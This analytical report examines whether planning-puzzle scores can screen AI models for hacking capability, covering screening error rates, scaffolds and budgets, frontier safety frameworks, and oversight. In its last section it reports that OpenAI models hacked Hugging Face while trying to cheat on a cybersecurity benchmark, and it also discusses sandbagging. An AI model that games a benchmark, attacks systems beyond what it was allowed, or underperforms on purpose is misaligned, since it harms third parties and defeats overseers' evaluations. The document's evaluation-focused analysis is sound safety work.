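Rodriguez and colleagues test planning in a security setting, using 50 challenges that include simulated networks requiring strategic planning and several other skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, solved 11 of the 50. It often fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of a failed attempt, and it made simple syntax errors in its commands. A planning puzzle might have revealed the problems with strategy but not the syntax errors.

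The framework is meant to estimate how much cheaper a model makes an attack. A puzzle score could contribute to that estimate only if someone converted it into working days saved, which nobody appears to have attempted.

### Fifty models and two kinds of error

Evaluators could also use a planning test to decide which models need a full hacking evaluation. Suppose 10 of 50 models are dangerous, and the test flags 80% of the dangerous models and clears 85% of the others.

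| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not dangerous | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 14 | 36 | 50 |

The evaluators would run 14 full evaluations instead of 50 and still find eight of the ten dangerous models. About 6% of the cleared models would be dangerous, compared with 20% of the original 50.

Clearing a dangerous model is usually a worse error than flagging a safe one, because the full evaluation will correct a false alarm, but a dangerous model will go undetected if cleared models get no further testing. With an open-weight model the mistake is permanent, because the developer can't recall the copies. False alarms are a serious problem mainly if they lead straight to restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, which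 would be a lot to impose because of a puzzle score.

Let *F* be the cost of a full evaluation and *M* the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model by mistake. Screening saves 36*F* but adds 2*M* in expected harm so, ignoring the small cost of the puzzles, it is worthwhile only if *M* is less than 18*F*.

A full evaluation can be cheap once the test exists. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on AISI's Zero Energy range cost roughly $2,000 in total, excluding staff time and the work of building the range. Even if an evaluation cost $100,000, screening would pay only if the expected harm from a miss were below $1.8 million. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that include a single incident causing more than $1 billion of damage. If a miss carried a 1% chance of such an incident, the expected harm would be more than $10 million. On these figures, developers should fully evaluate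 every leading model, whatever its planning score.

Evaluators can miss fewer dangerous models by flagging more models for full evaluation. If a stricter version of the test caught 90% of the dangerous models and cleared 70% of the others, it would miss one dangerous model and raise 12 false alarms. Evaluators would have to run seven more full evaluations to catch one more dangerous model, which is worthwhile unless a miss would do very little harm.

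Screening is more useful when there are too many models to test fully. Anyone can modify an open-weight model and publish the result, so there may be thousands of versions. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the original test would still flag eight and miss two, but it would also flag about 150 safe ones. Only about 5% of the flagged models would be dangerous, but evaluators would examine fewer than 160 models instead of 1,000.

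The 80% detection rate would also need evidence. If a test catches eight dangerous models out of ten, its true rate could be from about 49% to 94%. To show with 95% confidence that the test misses fewer than 5%, evaluators would have to try it on 59 independent dangerous models without a miss, and that many probably do not exist.

### How a dangerous model can get a low score

An inability argument relies on low scores, so anything that lowers a score artificially can make a dangerous model look safe. A weak scaffold can do this, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that a benchmark's scaffold is only one of many that an attacker could build. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and human expertise. Slater has an interest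 in the claim because Armadin sells AI-based security testing, but it illustrates how much a determined user might improve a model's performance.

Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators match their effort to the attacker's sophistication. For the most sophisticated attackers, evaluators should try the best available prompts, tools and additional training until further work brings little improvement. This advice is hard to apply to a planning test because the best available tool is a planning program, and a model that uses one is no longer being tested on its own planning. But a score obtained without the program may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

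Small budgets also lower scores. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed 30 commands per challenge. An agent that completed one step per command could not finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, under that limit. Token limits can lower puzzle scores in the same way. At the rate Gemini 3 Pro used tokens on Blocksworld, a 10,000-token limit would have stopped it after roughly 200 steps.

When a planning score is used to argue that a model is safe to release, a refusal shouldn't count as a failure, because the argument is about what the model could do without safeguards. Models have less reason to refuse planning puzzles than security tasks, since the puzzles contain nothing harmful, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still refused some of them.

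Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the leading models very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) recommends finding a way to overcome it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. A harmless puzzle probably gives a model less reason to underperform than a hacking test does. But if developers announced that puzzle scores decide releases, later models might learn this from their training data, and the advantage could disappear.

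Training a model on correct solutions can also bring out ability it is hiding. This is easier for planning puzzles than for hacking, because planning programs can supply as many solutions as evaluators want. But it is hard to tell whether the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one.

A planning score could also help evaluators check a hacking test. If a new model plans and codes much better than its predecessors but hacks no better, evaluators have a reason to look for refusals, a poor scaffold or sandbagging. The gap wouldn't prove any of these, and o1-preview showed a similar gap without refusing anything.

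### What current frameworks use

The Frontier Model Forum compared six developers' cyber thresholds in early 2026, and none of the six uses a general planning score as a trigger. Microsoft's lowest risk level describes a model that "cannot meaningfully plan or execute a cyberattack", but this refers to planning attacks, not solving puzzles. The Forum also lists the cyber benchmarks its members cite, which include the coding test SWE-bench Verified but no planning benchmark. Developers evidently accept coding, a general skill, as relevant evidence.

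The category closest to planning in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It combines planning with execution. It is only a research category, and the extra safeguards report linked to it is required only when a model reaches a High or Critical level in another area, such as cybersecurity. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the category may change.

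Developers do use other proxies. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that roughly indicate whether a model has reached a new risk level. Some can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't establish it. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour and expensive outside evaluations. The Forum suggests a similar sequence, which first checks how much computing power training used and then compares the model's general capability with a reference model's. A planning test could be part of this second check. A high score would lead to fuller testing, but a low score would not be grounds for skipping it.

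OpenAI used the same cautious reasoning in its decisions about Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites coding and cybersecurity evaluations and expert assessments as the reasons OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. A developer can also release a model to a limited set of users. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI gave only a small group of vetted customers access to that model.

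According to Axios, American agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the leading models, and outsiders can't see whether it tests planning. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and the framework's cyber risk levels don't mention a planning test.

### What gave warning of the Hugging Face breach

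In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown weaknesses. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI published the day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, argues that the models' ability to do this was no surprise, although the details would have been hard to predict.

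Epoch bases this argument on expert assessments and five sets of cyber tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges, and Irregular's CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber. AISI had found that Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network. Irregular had found that Sol could discover unknown weaknesses in widely used software and mobile devices. Sol was also far above the earlier trend on Epoch's index of exploit skills, so extrapolating from older models would have underestimated it.

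All of these measure hacking directly, and Epoch cites no planning scores. Its argument therefore supports testing for the dangerous ability itself, but it doesn't show that a planning test would have failed to give warning. Epoch also made the argument after the breach, when it was easy to pick out the results that suggested it was coming. A forecast published beforehand would have been stronger evidence.

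Results from Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles suggest that a planning screen could have missed Sol. Three other models did better than Sol on the longer boards, so a threshold set to flag only the best planners would have cleared Sol, which took part in the breach. A lower threshold would have flagged it, but nobody had a good reason to choose one in July, and these results came later. No planning score could have shown that the models would attack a real company to cheat on a test.

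A check before release would also have come too late, because the breach happened during testing and OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. A planning test could help at that stage because a model can take it without tools, before anyone gives it a command line and a hacking task. A high score would be a reason to isolate the model more strictly during the hacking tests, but a low score would not justify relaxing the isolation.
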